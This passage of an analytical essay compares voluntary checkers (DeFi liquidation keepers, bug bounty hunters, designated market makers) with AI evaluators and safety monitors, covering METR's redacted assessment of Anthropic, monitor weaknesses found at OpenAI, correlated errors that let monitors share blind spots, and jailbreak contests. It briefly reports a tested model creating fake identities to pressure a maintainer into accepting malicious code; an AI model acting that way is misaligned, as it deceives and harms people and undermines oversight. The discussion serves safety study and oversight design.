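The larger restriction was on publication, where Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is believable because METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the things it could not describe.

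The redactions matter because the estimate depends heavily on judgement. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure gave 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Readers have to trust METR's choice within that range because much of what persuaded METR is missing from the published version.

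After its earlier pilot with four companies, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its report. One comparison does not establish a trend, and the two assessments covered different subjects. But a kind of wrong-way risk could arise, in which public scrutiny weakens as the risk grows. The more AI speeds up research, the more valuable evidence of the speedup is to rivals, and the more a company will want to keep it private.

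So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, which gives it access. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to tell readers that redactions had affected the evidence. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead to METR losing access in future, and that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

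### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

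The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what information the three shared and what the policies allowed. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, its staff may become more cautious with evaluators because they may not know what they are allowed to share. METR's evidence at Anthropic came in substantial part from about 15 interviews, and an evaluator who hears only approved answers learns less from interviews. There is no public evidence yet that OpenAI's staff have become less open with METR.

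The case also complicates the comparison between bounty hunters and in-house teams. Employees have a duty to turn up, but their employer can end their employment, whereas a bounty hunter who is banned from a company's programme does not lose a salary.

### Six companies looking for auditors at once

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

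Because they share a deadline, six companies will be looking for the same kind of expert in the same weeks. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. The same team would need 66 weeks to do six assessments of that size one after another. Ordinary audits of internal controls should be quicker, and a large consulting firm can move staff onto them, but far fewer people have the knowledge of advanced models that Anthropic asks of its evaluators.

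Several serious incidents at once would put the same evaluators under more pressure. No public record shows how they cope with this, but two recent cases show how much of their time a single problem can take. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal agents. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute then had to investigate its own test, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

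Suppose a team of ten evaluators faces incidents at three companies, and each incident needs five people for three weeks. The team can investigate two at once, so the third company waits three weeks even if every evaluator is willing to work and all the companies grant access. A higher fee could move that company up the queue, but only by making another wait. The limit is the number of trained evaluators, which no reward can increase within a week.

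### Monitors that always run but may miss the same things

An automated monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that examines what an AI system receives or does and flags or blocks whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic runs monitors called safety classifiers alongside Fable 5. The participation condition doesn't apply to them, because a classifier isn't paid and has no alternative use for its time. It runs even when stress is highest, as long as the developer has enough computing power.

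The developer, however, faces a similar calculation when deciding how strict to make the monitor. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A wider margin stops more attacks but annoys more customers. In a race to release, a company might narrow it to win customers, and the change would affect every request at once, whereas keepers leave one by one. For Fable 5, though, Anthropic made the margin wider than for earlier models.

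That caution in a monitor protecting one system can deprive bounty hunters of a tool for checking others. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block activities including penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work, at least until the company has better ways to identify trustworthy users.

A monitor can also be in place and still fail. The METR and Redwood exercise found weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI used up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

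Because the same program watches every conversation, a blind spot in it affects all of them at once. This is the most extreme case of the premise about a shared shock, since a thousand copies of one monitor provide no more variety than one. Adding a monitor from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that different models' mistakes overlap a good deal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models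 had highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and architectures.

The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both will be wrong together. It is also uninformative for monitors that must answer "dangerous" or "safe", because there is only one wrong answer and two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed a more useful measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

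similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement accounts for each model's accuracy, so two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. A score of 0 means the models' mistakes are no more alike than they would be by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

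Suppose two monitors each catch 90 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82 percent of these actions (0.9² + 0.1²), and both miss 1 percent. With a similarity of 0.4, they agree on 89.2 percent and both miss 4.6 percent. With a similarity of 0.8, both miss 8.2 percent, so the second monitor adds very little to the first, which misses 10 percent alone.

Goel and colleagues examined 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. When nine models judged other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer that uses one model to check another could therefore get an overly favorable result if the two share weaknesses. In experiments where a stronger model learned from a weaker model's labels, the stronger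 model improved more when their knowledge differed, which is an argument for choosing monitors that differ from the models they check.

Both studies used models now well behind the best, and tested them mostly on exam-style questions with known answers. Watching an agent for dangerous actions is a different task, and neither study measured how often monitors from different companies miss the same dangerous action. If models' mistakes have kept converging as the models improved, the problem is worse today, but that is an extrapolation.

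Faults shared by many models also affect bounty hunters. In Gray Swan's first contest in 2024, contestants fairly easily jailbroke models from all the vendors, though some models took hours. A hunter whose attack works on five companies' models might collect five rewards, which makes widespread faults more profitable to look for. But many hunters may find the same attack, and under a first-finder rule most of them would earn nothing. In private programmes, a hunter who has signed one company's non-disclosure agreement may not be free to warn the other four.

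### How far the comparison with keepers goes

Bounties and contests for AI flaws resemble liquidation in that participation is voluntary, losers earn nothing, and a few specialists take most of the money. As with keepers, the number of participants is a poor guide to how much protection they provide. A monitor that runs on every request but shares the model's blind spot is somewhat like the keepers who liquidated sound loans in March 2026, since both relied on a faulty picture of what was safe.

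Keepers can see when a loan's health factor falls below 1, but bounty hunters have no comparable automatic signal that an AI model has become dangerous. Even with extensive non-public data, METR could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company had set. People may therefore disagree about whether a crisis has started, and checkers who are free to help may not know they are needed.

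Proving a flaw is also slow, because a model can respond differently each time to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt injection works 55 percent of the time, just above OpenAI's minimum of 50 percent. If a reviewer tries it ten times, it has about a 26 percent chance of working fewer than five times and appearing to fall short. An attack that works 40 percent of the time is below the minimum, but an attacker who used it against 1,000 agents would still hijack about 400. Anthropic likewise pays nothing for a security report that lacks enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. Such rules keep out false reports, but they also reduce a bounty hunter's chance of being paid for a real one.

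The critics' claim is hard to test on AI mainly because there is no record of the flaws that testers miss. A blockchain records the loans that keepers missed as well as those they closed. Anthropic's challenge recorded attempts (300,000 chats) and successes (four winning teams), but nobody knows how many jailbreaks remained.

An analyst could estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two groups' findings, as biologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. If one group finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 are the same, the estimate is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60 flaws. The method assumes that the groups search independently. If both use similar AI tools and 10 of their findings are the same, the estimate falls to 30, even if the true number is still 60.

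## Designs that keep checkers present under stress

The critics' argument depends on all of its premises, so a designer can change whichever one is easiest. For example, rewards can rise along with costs, or a contract can require checkers to act. These remedies cost money, and some introduce new ways to fail. The best-documented attempt is MakerDAO's replacement for the auctions that failed in March 2020.

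### Rewards that rise until someone accepts

In April 2021, MakerDAO began selling collateral in auctions where the asking price starts high and drops until somebody buys. This addresses the concern that the job pays less under stress, because the discount grows until it covers keepers' costs that day, and nobody has to vote on a higher bonus during a crash.

MakerDAO's *MIP45* (2021), the specification for the new system, sets out the procedure:

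1. A keeper reports an unsafe loan, and the protocol takes over the debt and the collateral.
2. The asking price starts above the oracle price, by 20 percent in MakerDAO's example.
3. The price falls on a fixed schedule. Tian and Zhu (2025), in *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi*, give the rate as 1 percent every 90 seconds.
4. Any keeper can buy any part of the collateral at the current price and receives it immediately.
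5. When sales have covered the debt and penalty, the borrower gets the remaining collateral back.
6. If the price falls too far or too much time passes, sales stop until somebody restarts the auction from the latest oracle price.

Take the March 2020 lot again, with 50 ETH at 136 dollars each and 5,123 Dai to raise. Suppose the oracle price is accurate and sales stop once the asking price falls below 60 percent of its starting level, which is another of MakerDAO's example settings.

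| Time | Asking price | Compared with market | ETH sold | ETH returned to borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 163.20 Dai | 20% above | 31.4 | 18.6 |
| 33 minutes | 130.83 Dai | 4% below | 39.2 | 10.8 |
| 52.5 minutes | 114.80 Dai | 16% below | 44.6 | 5.4 |
| 75 minutes | 98.74 Dai | 27% below | 50 | 0 |

A keeper who needs a 3 percent discount buys after 33 minutes. If a crash raises the required discount to 15 percent, the keeper buys about 20 minutes later, and the protocol still gets its 5,123 Dai. In March 2020, a keeper with no rivals paid one wei. Under this design, a keeper with no rivals could wait for the last price, but would still pay 4,937 Dai for the lot, more than the 4,533 Dai of debt.

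Because the sale settles at once, keepers can also use flash loans instead of their own money. But MakerDAO warns that bots can copy a transaction that needs no capital and get their copy processed first, so the keeper who found the opportunity earns nothing. It advises keepers to use contracts that only they can operate and to put in some of their own money.

The results have been good so far. Tian and Zhu found an average discount of 1.8 percent, compared with Aave's fixed 5 percent, though an average could hide larger discounts in the worst hours. From May 2021 to May 2022, a single bidder repaid the whole debt in 92 percent of auctions. The small average discount suggests that these bidders still expected rivals, since a keeper who expected none would have waited for a much larger discount. Kjäer reported in August 2021 that almost all of the new auctions had covered their debt, but cautioned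 that the system still needed a thorough evaluation under stress.

Tian and Zhu also modelled keepers who decide whether to pay a fixed cost to take part. In the model, auctions attract more keepers than a fixed discount does because the expected profit is higher. When taking part is expensive, auctions therefore close more loans, which is encouraging for coverage. But they also put more collateral on the market, which pushes its price down further and may hurt other borrowers with the same collateral.

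Rising rewards are harder to use in bug bounties, because a hunter who is the only one to know about a flaw can wait for the bounty to grow while users remain exposed.

### When congestion blocks the bids

A keeper who is willing to buy at 130 Dai may be unable to get a transaction through until the price has fallen to 110. Moallemi and Robinson (2024), in *Loss-Versus-Fair*, calculated how much a seller loses because buyers can act only when the network produces a block:

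expected loss = 1 ÷ [1 + (*d* ÷ *v*²) × (√(1 + 2*v*² ÷ (*d*²*t*)) − 1)]

Here *d* is how fast the asking price falls relative to the market price, *v* is the volatility of the market price, and *t* is the average time between blocks. If volatility is 5 percent a day, the asking price falls 0.01 percent a second, and blocks are 12 seconds apart on average, the seller loses about 0.13 percent.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the loss under congestion if *t* is the wait until a bid can get through. With volatility of 40 percent a day and the usual 12-second wait, the loss is 0.4 percent. If bids get through only every ten minutes on average, it is 6.4 percent. A slower price decline would reduce the 6.4 percent loss, but never below about 2.3 percent, and each sale would take longer. So congestion can be expensive without bringing back the near-zero prices of 2020, as long as some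 bids arrive before the auction stops.

An outdated oracle price could do more harm. MakerDAO's oracle price is one to two hours behind the market. If it is $166 when ETH is worth $120, the auction opens at $199.20 and stops before the asking price falls below $120. Nobody has a reason to buy, and after 75 minutes somebody has to send another transaction through the congested network to restart the auction.

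Letting the price fall further before a restart would reduce repeated restarts but weaken the protection against very low bids, so no setting is best for both problems. MakerDAO's *Max Auction Drawdown* warns that an earlier stop may cause repeated restarts, while a later one may let collateral sell below market value if a disruption prevents bidding.

### Extra pay for small loans

When gas fees are high, a percentage reward gives checkers little reason to act on small loans. The 2021 system can therefore pay the checker who triggers an auction a flat sum, which can cover gas, plus a percentage of the debt.

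If the flat reward for reporting a loan is too large, borrowers can make money by having their own loans liquidated. Suppose the reward is 300 Dai and the liquidation penalty is 13 percent. A borrower with a 2,000 Dai loan pays a penalty of 260 Dai and collects 300. Ignoring gas, this is profitable for any loan below about 2,308 Dai, so the protocol needs a minimum loan size of at least that. The right reward is hard to work out by hand. In *StableSims*, Kirillov and Chung (2022) simulated MakerDAO to look for good settings.

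### Limits on how much is for sale at once

MakerDAO caps the total debt and penalties in active auctions, both overall and for each type of collateral. If auctioning another loan's collateral would exceed a cap, the protocol auctions only part of it. This helps keep the need for checks from rising all at once, because a keeper can sell one batch before the next arrives.

With a cap of 1 million Dai and half-hour auctions, the protocol could sell collateral for 2 million Dai of debt an hour. Auctioning the collateral for the roughly 18 million Dai of debt liquidated on 12 and 13 March 2020 would have taken nine hours if it had all come due at once. Keepers would never have needed more than 1 million Dai at a time, whereas they needed about 4.1 million in the busiest hour of those two days.

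Collateral can keep losing value during the wait. If ETH falls 3 percent an hour, a loan that starts with collateral worth 150 percent of its debt ends the nine hours at 114 percent. At 5 percent an hour, it ends at 95 percent, and the protocol has bad debt. Aave's ETH-backed loans become unsafe at about 120 percent, and a loan starting at that level would end at 92 percent even with the slower fall. A cap is therefore much safer for a lender that requires a lot of collateral.

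MakerDAO notes that a cap set too high can create a shortage of Dai and let forced sales push down the collateral's price. It also notes that someone can abuse the cap when auctions are close to the limit by buying a little collateral to make room, triggering a small liquidation for the reward, and repeating the process.

A bug bounty could similarly limit how many unreviewed reports each hunter may have at once. That would slow down people who submit hundreds of AI-written reports, but a hunter who found several serious flaws would have to hold some back. Anyone with several accounts could also get around the limit.

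### Does a duty to be present help?

Stock markets provide the best evidence on paying checkers to be available. Some market makers take part voluntarily. Others, called designated market makers, agree with an exchange to keep offering to buy and sell, usually in return for lower fees or payments.

In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Some critics said that many fast-trading firms had switched off their programs. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko and co-authors, examined transaction records for the main US stock-index future and found that the most active high-frequency traders, who had no duty to trade, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This is evidence that the busiest traders did not leave in large numbers, but it covers only one market and one crash. Coverage could still have fallen, because trading as usual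 is not enough when the number of sellers surges.

Anand and Venkataraman (2016), in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making*, found that market makers on the Toronto Stock Exchange scaled back together when conditions were unfavourable, as the critics would expect. But market makers also participated more and earned higher profits when volatility was higher, which is evidence that turbulence can attract checkers as well as drive them away. In a 2015 draft, Anand and Venkataraman also report that the designated market maker reduced the harm when the others withdrew at the same time.

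Simple comparisons of markets with and without designated market makers can mislead, because exchanges and companies choose where to use them. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) avoids this problem by studying two technical failures that halted separate US exchanges in the same week of July 2015. Trading conditions worsened across the whole market after the halt that removed designated market makers, but trading became no harder after the one that removed voluntary market makers.

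The second halt was at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). According to SEC (2016), the US markets regulator's data report, the average gap between buying and selling prices for NYSE-listed shares grew by 47 percent between 11:24 and 11:43 that morning. The value of shares on offer at the best prices fell by 20 percent.

Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2018), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, note that the NYSE's closure removed more than its designated market makers, because other exchanges rely on it for price information and some traders keep their computers close to its own. They therefore studied a rule that changes the market makers' duty while the exchange stays open. If a stock's average daily volume was below 1 million shares in the previous month, its designated market maker must match the best available price 15 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and earns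 0.35 cents per share instead of 0.30. Trading conditions were better just below the threshold than just above it, and there was no such jump at false thresholds of 0.5 million and 1.5 million shares.

Most of the improvement came on other exchanges. Bessembinder and colleagues think rival traders offer better prices when they know they can sell unwanted shares to the designated market maker. If so, a checker on retainer could encourage voluntary checkers to take part rather than replace them. But the market maker's pay and duties change at the same threshold, so the study cannot show which matters.

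### Why the duty failed when many shares fell together

None of the evidence from July 2015 or the NYSE threshold comes from a crash. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, studied sharp falls using every order for 37 large French shares in 2013. They found 148 falls, averaging 1.35 percent and typically lasting 9.5 minutes.

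In 121 of these, one or a few shares fell, and designated market makers bought while others sold. The other 27 came from two days on which 13 or 14 shares fell together. On those days the designated market makers joined the selling despite their duty, and slower traders with no duty bought. An alternative analysis, based on Kirilenko and co-authors' model, largely confirmed the results. Two days are a small sample, but they are the closest match in these studies to correlated stress.

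The contract helps explain why. It required designated market makers to be present 95 percent of the time, and trading lasted eight and a half hours a day. They could therefore be absent for 25 minutes, more than twice the length of a typical fall, without breaking the rule. They could also stay "present" by offering to buy at a price far below the market.

The penalty, losing a fee advantage, was small too. A designated market maker could earn up to 22 euros for providing 1 million euros of trades, while an ordinary trader paid 55, so the advantage was worth up to 77 euros per million. Buying 1 million euros of shares just before a lasting 1.35 percent fall costs 13,500 euros, as much as the full fee advantage on about 175 million euros of trades.

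Evidence from the Covid-19 crash is less direct. Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch found in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* that trading costs and pricing errors rose for the affected shares, compared with others, after the NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020. That shows the value of people on the floor, but some of them were not designated market makers. Mackintosh (2020), chief economist at Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, is more sceptical. He notes in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* that most orders sent specifically to NYSE market makers and floor brokers arrive around the opening and closing auctions.

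### What a retainer should require

A useful retainer would measure the checker's presence during stress instead of averaging it over a month, and would specify what the checker has to do. For example, a standby bidder for MakerDAO might have to buy any unsold collateral at 20 percent below the oracle price, up to 5 million Dai. The penalty for staying away would have to exceed the bidder's likely loss from buying.

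Keeping 5 million Dai ready for a standby bidder would cost about 250,000 Dai a year at 5 percent interest, before any payment for risk. MakerDAO's shortfall in March 2020 was 5.4 million. If the bidder could have prevented all of it, the arrangement would pay for itself as long as a similar shortfall would otherwise occur at least once every 21 years. The bidder would have to hold the Dai in advance, because a promise to buy it during a crash would fail when other keepers ran short.

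Bug bounty programs are usually short of people to review reports, so the money is better spent on reserve triage staff. The team in the earlier example could sort five reports a day but received seven. Reserve staff who could sort three more a day would shrink the backlog. They need to know the software before the surge begins and be reserved for one client, because in an emergency like Log4Shell every client of a shared triage service would call on the same day.

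### Different suppliers

A duty to act does not help a checker whose network connection or trading venue has failed. A varied group of checkers makes it less likely that one shock will keep them all away, as in the earlier four-checker example. After March 2020, MakerDAO similarly called for a more diverse group of keepers and warned against relying on one or two central exchanges for Dai.

MakerDAO's 2021 auctions helped because they let keepers draw on Dai from many trading programs. But keepers that use flash loans all depend on the same blockchain, and often on the same pools of buyers. A standby bidder with its own cash and customers elsewhere adds more protection than another flash-loan bot, and it will charge for keeping that separate capacity available.

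Moving to a cheaper network can reduce the shared risk from fees. Zbandut and Goldstein cite a study by Iftikhar, Wei and colleagues of daily data on Aave and Compound from 2021 to 2024. For version 2 protocols on Ethereum, a 1 percent increase in liquidations was associated with a 0.01 percent fall in the value users kept there. For version 3 protocols on the cheaper network Arbitrum, it was associated with a 0.07 percent rise. Zbandut and Goldstein see this as support for better design and cheaper execution. It is weak evidence that the network contributed, because the software also changed and the value of deposits does not measure coverage.

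### Drills and planted faults

When real faults are rare, checkers have little to earn and few chances to discover that their tools no longer work. An organisation can plant faults and pay people who find them. Airport scanners similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Planted faults also let a company estimate what share of the real faults hunters have found. Suppose it plants 20 faults and hunters find 15 of them, along with 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, hunters have found about 75 percent of the real faults, so about ten remain. With only 20 planted faults, though, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

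An attacker might find a planted flaw before a checker does, so it belongs in a test copy with no real data. Planted flaws also create extra reports for review staff, so adding them during a surge would be unwise.

A lending protocol could test whether keepers respond when the network is busy by running drills on its live network. It would let small loans of its own become unsafe at random times, including hours when fees are high. Each loan has to be big enough for the keeper's bonus to cover the cost of liquidating it. In the earlier example, the break-even loan at 1,000 gwei was 16,000 dollars, so the keeper's 5 percent bonus would cost the protocol 800 dollars. Fifty such drills a year would cost 40,000 dollars in bonuses.

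A cheaper option is to simulate a crash. Chaos Labs' *Maker Simulation Series* recreates the March 2020 crash by applying a 43 percent fall in the price of ETH to a copy of MakerDAO. This can reveal broken software, like the Maker Foundation's bot that day, but not whether keepers would risk their own money in a real crash.

### Deposits and proof

The limited time of reviewers needs protection too. One way to discourage false reports is to charge a deposit and return it if the report is accepted. If a hunter's time costs nothing, sending a report pays when

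chance of acceptance > deposit ÷ (bounty + deposit)

With a 500-dollar bounty and a 30-dollar deposit, a hunter needs at least a 5.7 percent chance of being right to break even, which would stop most people who send machine-written guesses. With a 100-dollar deposit, the hunter needs a 16.7 percent chance. In curl's good years, only 15.4 percent of reports were real vulnerabilities, so the average hunter from that period would have lost money by reporting.

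The deposit should therefore be small, and the company should keep it only when a report is nonsense, not when an honest hunter is mistaken. Even a small deposit excludes newcomers who have little money or cannot easily make international payments. It also makes hunters depend more on the reviewers' fairness, and a slow review ties up their money for longer.

Requiring a working demonstration avoids the payment problem and saves reviewers time. But it can delay an urgent warning and exclude people who notice a real weakness but can't exploit it. A programme could let hunters choose between a deposit and a demonstration, and require neither for warnings about attacks already under way. None of this helps when most reports are true, as they increasingly were at curl in 2026.

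### What should happen when nobody comes

Any of these remedies can fail, so a system also needs a safe default. MakerDAO's 2021 auctions have a circuit breaker with three levels. The mildest stops new liquidations, the next also prevents restarts of expired auctions, and the strictest stops purchases as well. MakerDAO's token holders can use the circuit breaker without the normal delay on rule changes.

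Pausing liquidations helps when a price is false, because it stops keepers from liquidating sound loans. If keepers are scarce during a real crash, however, a pause is a poor response because the collateral keeps losing value. The safer default then is to stop new borrowing but keep accepting repayments and bids. A single emergency switch that halts everything would block those too, so the two problems need separate controls.

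Pauses can also stop users from protecting themselves. Suppose a borrower with ETH collateral has a health factor of 1.05 when the protocol stops all transactions, and ETH falls 10 percent before transactions resume. The health factor is now 0.945, and a keeper may liquidate the loan before the borrower can add collateral. Borrowers should be able to repay during the pause or have some time to do so afterwards. If the protocol also blocks withdrawals, lenders who expect a pause have a reason to withdraw early, which can cause the shortage of funds that the pause was supposed to manage.

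An automatic pause could also let an attacker shut down the whole service without finding a flaw in it, by flooding the network to keep checkers away. The pause should therefore be narrow and end at a set time unless someone renews it.

### Comparing a bounty, a retainer and a mix

The cost of these arrangements depends heavily on the few stressed days. Consider 100 days, 98 of them calm with 10 cases a day and two stressed with 500 cases a day. Assume the following:

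- A bounty costs 100 dollars per case handled. Hunters handle every case on calm days and 60 percent on stressed days.
- A retained team costs 10 dollars a day for each case it could handle daily, whether or not the case arrives. On stressed days it manages 80 percent of its normal capacity.
- Each missed case causes 2,000 dollars of damage.
- In the mix, the retained team takes only the cases that hunters leave.

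| Arrangement | Payments | Cases missed | Damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty only | $158,000 | 400 | $800,000 | $958,000 |
| Retainer only, capacity 250 a day | $250,000 | 600 | $1,200,000 | $1,450,000 |
| Retainer only, capacity 625 a day | $625,000 | 0 | $0 | $625,000 |
| Bounty plus retainer with capacity 250 | $408,000 | 0 | $0 | $408,000 |

The mix is cheapest because the large retained team uses less than 2 percent of its capacity on calm days. Adding the smaller team to a bounty is worthwhile as long as a missed case costs more than 625 dollars and the team works at more than a quarter of its normal capacity on stressed days. The retainer is a waste of money if the shock that keeps hunters away also stops nearly all of the retained team's work.

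The mix can be the best choice even if hunters are not very reliable. If hunters handled fewer cases under stress, the retained team would have to be larger, but the mix would still cost less than a full retainer as long as hunters handled at least about 19 percent.

Raising the bounty is a weaker remedy under these assumptions. Quadrupling it on the two stressed days would increase hunters' coverage from 60 to about 79 percent if they responded at the upper end of Sridhar and Ng's estimate. The total cost would be about 831,000 dollars, less than with the ordinary bounty but twice as much as with the mix.

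The ranking changes if the crisis is worse than expected. If each stressed day brings 1,000 cases and hunters still handle 60 percent, the bounty alone costs about 1.8 million dollars in total and the mix about 1.3 million. The full retainer costs 2.6 million, because its team can handle only 500 cases a day.
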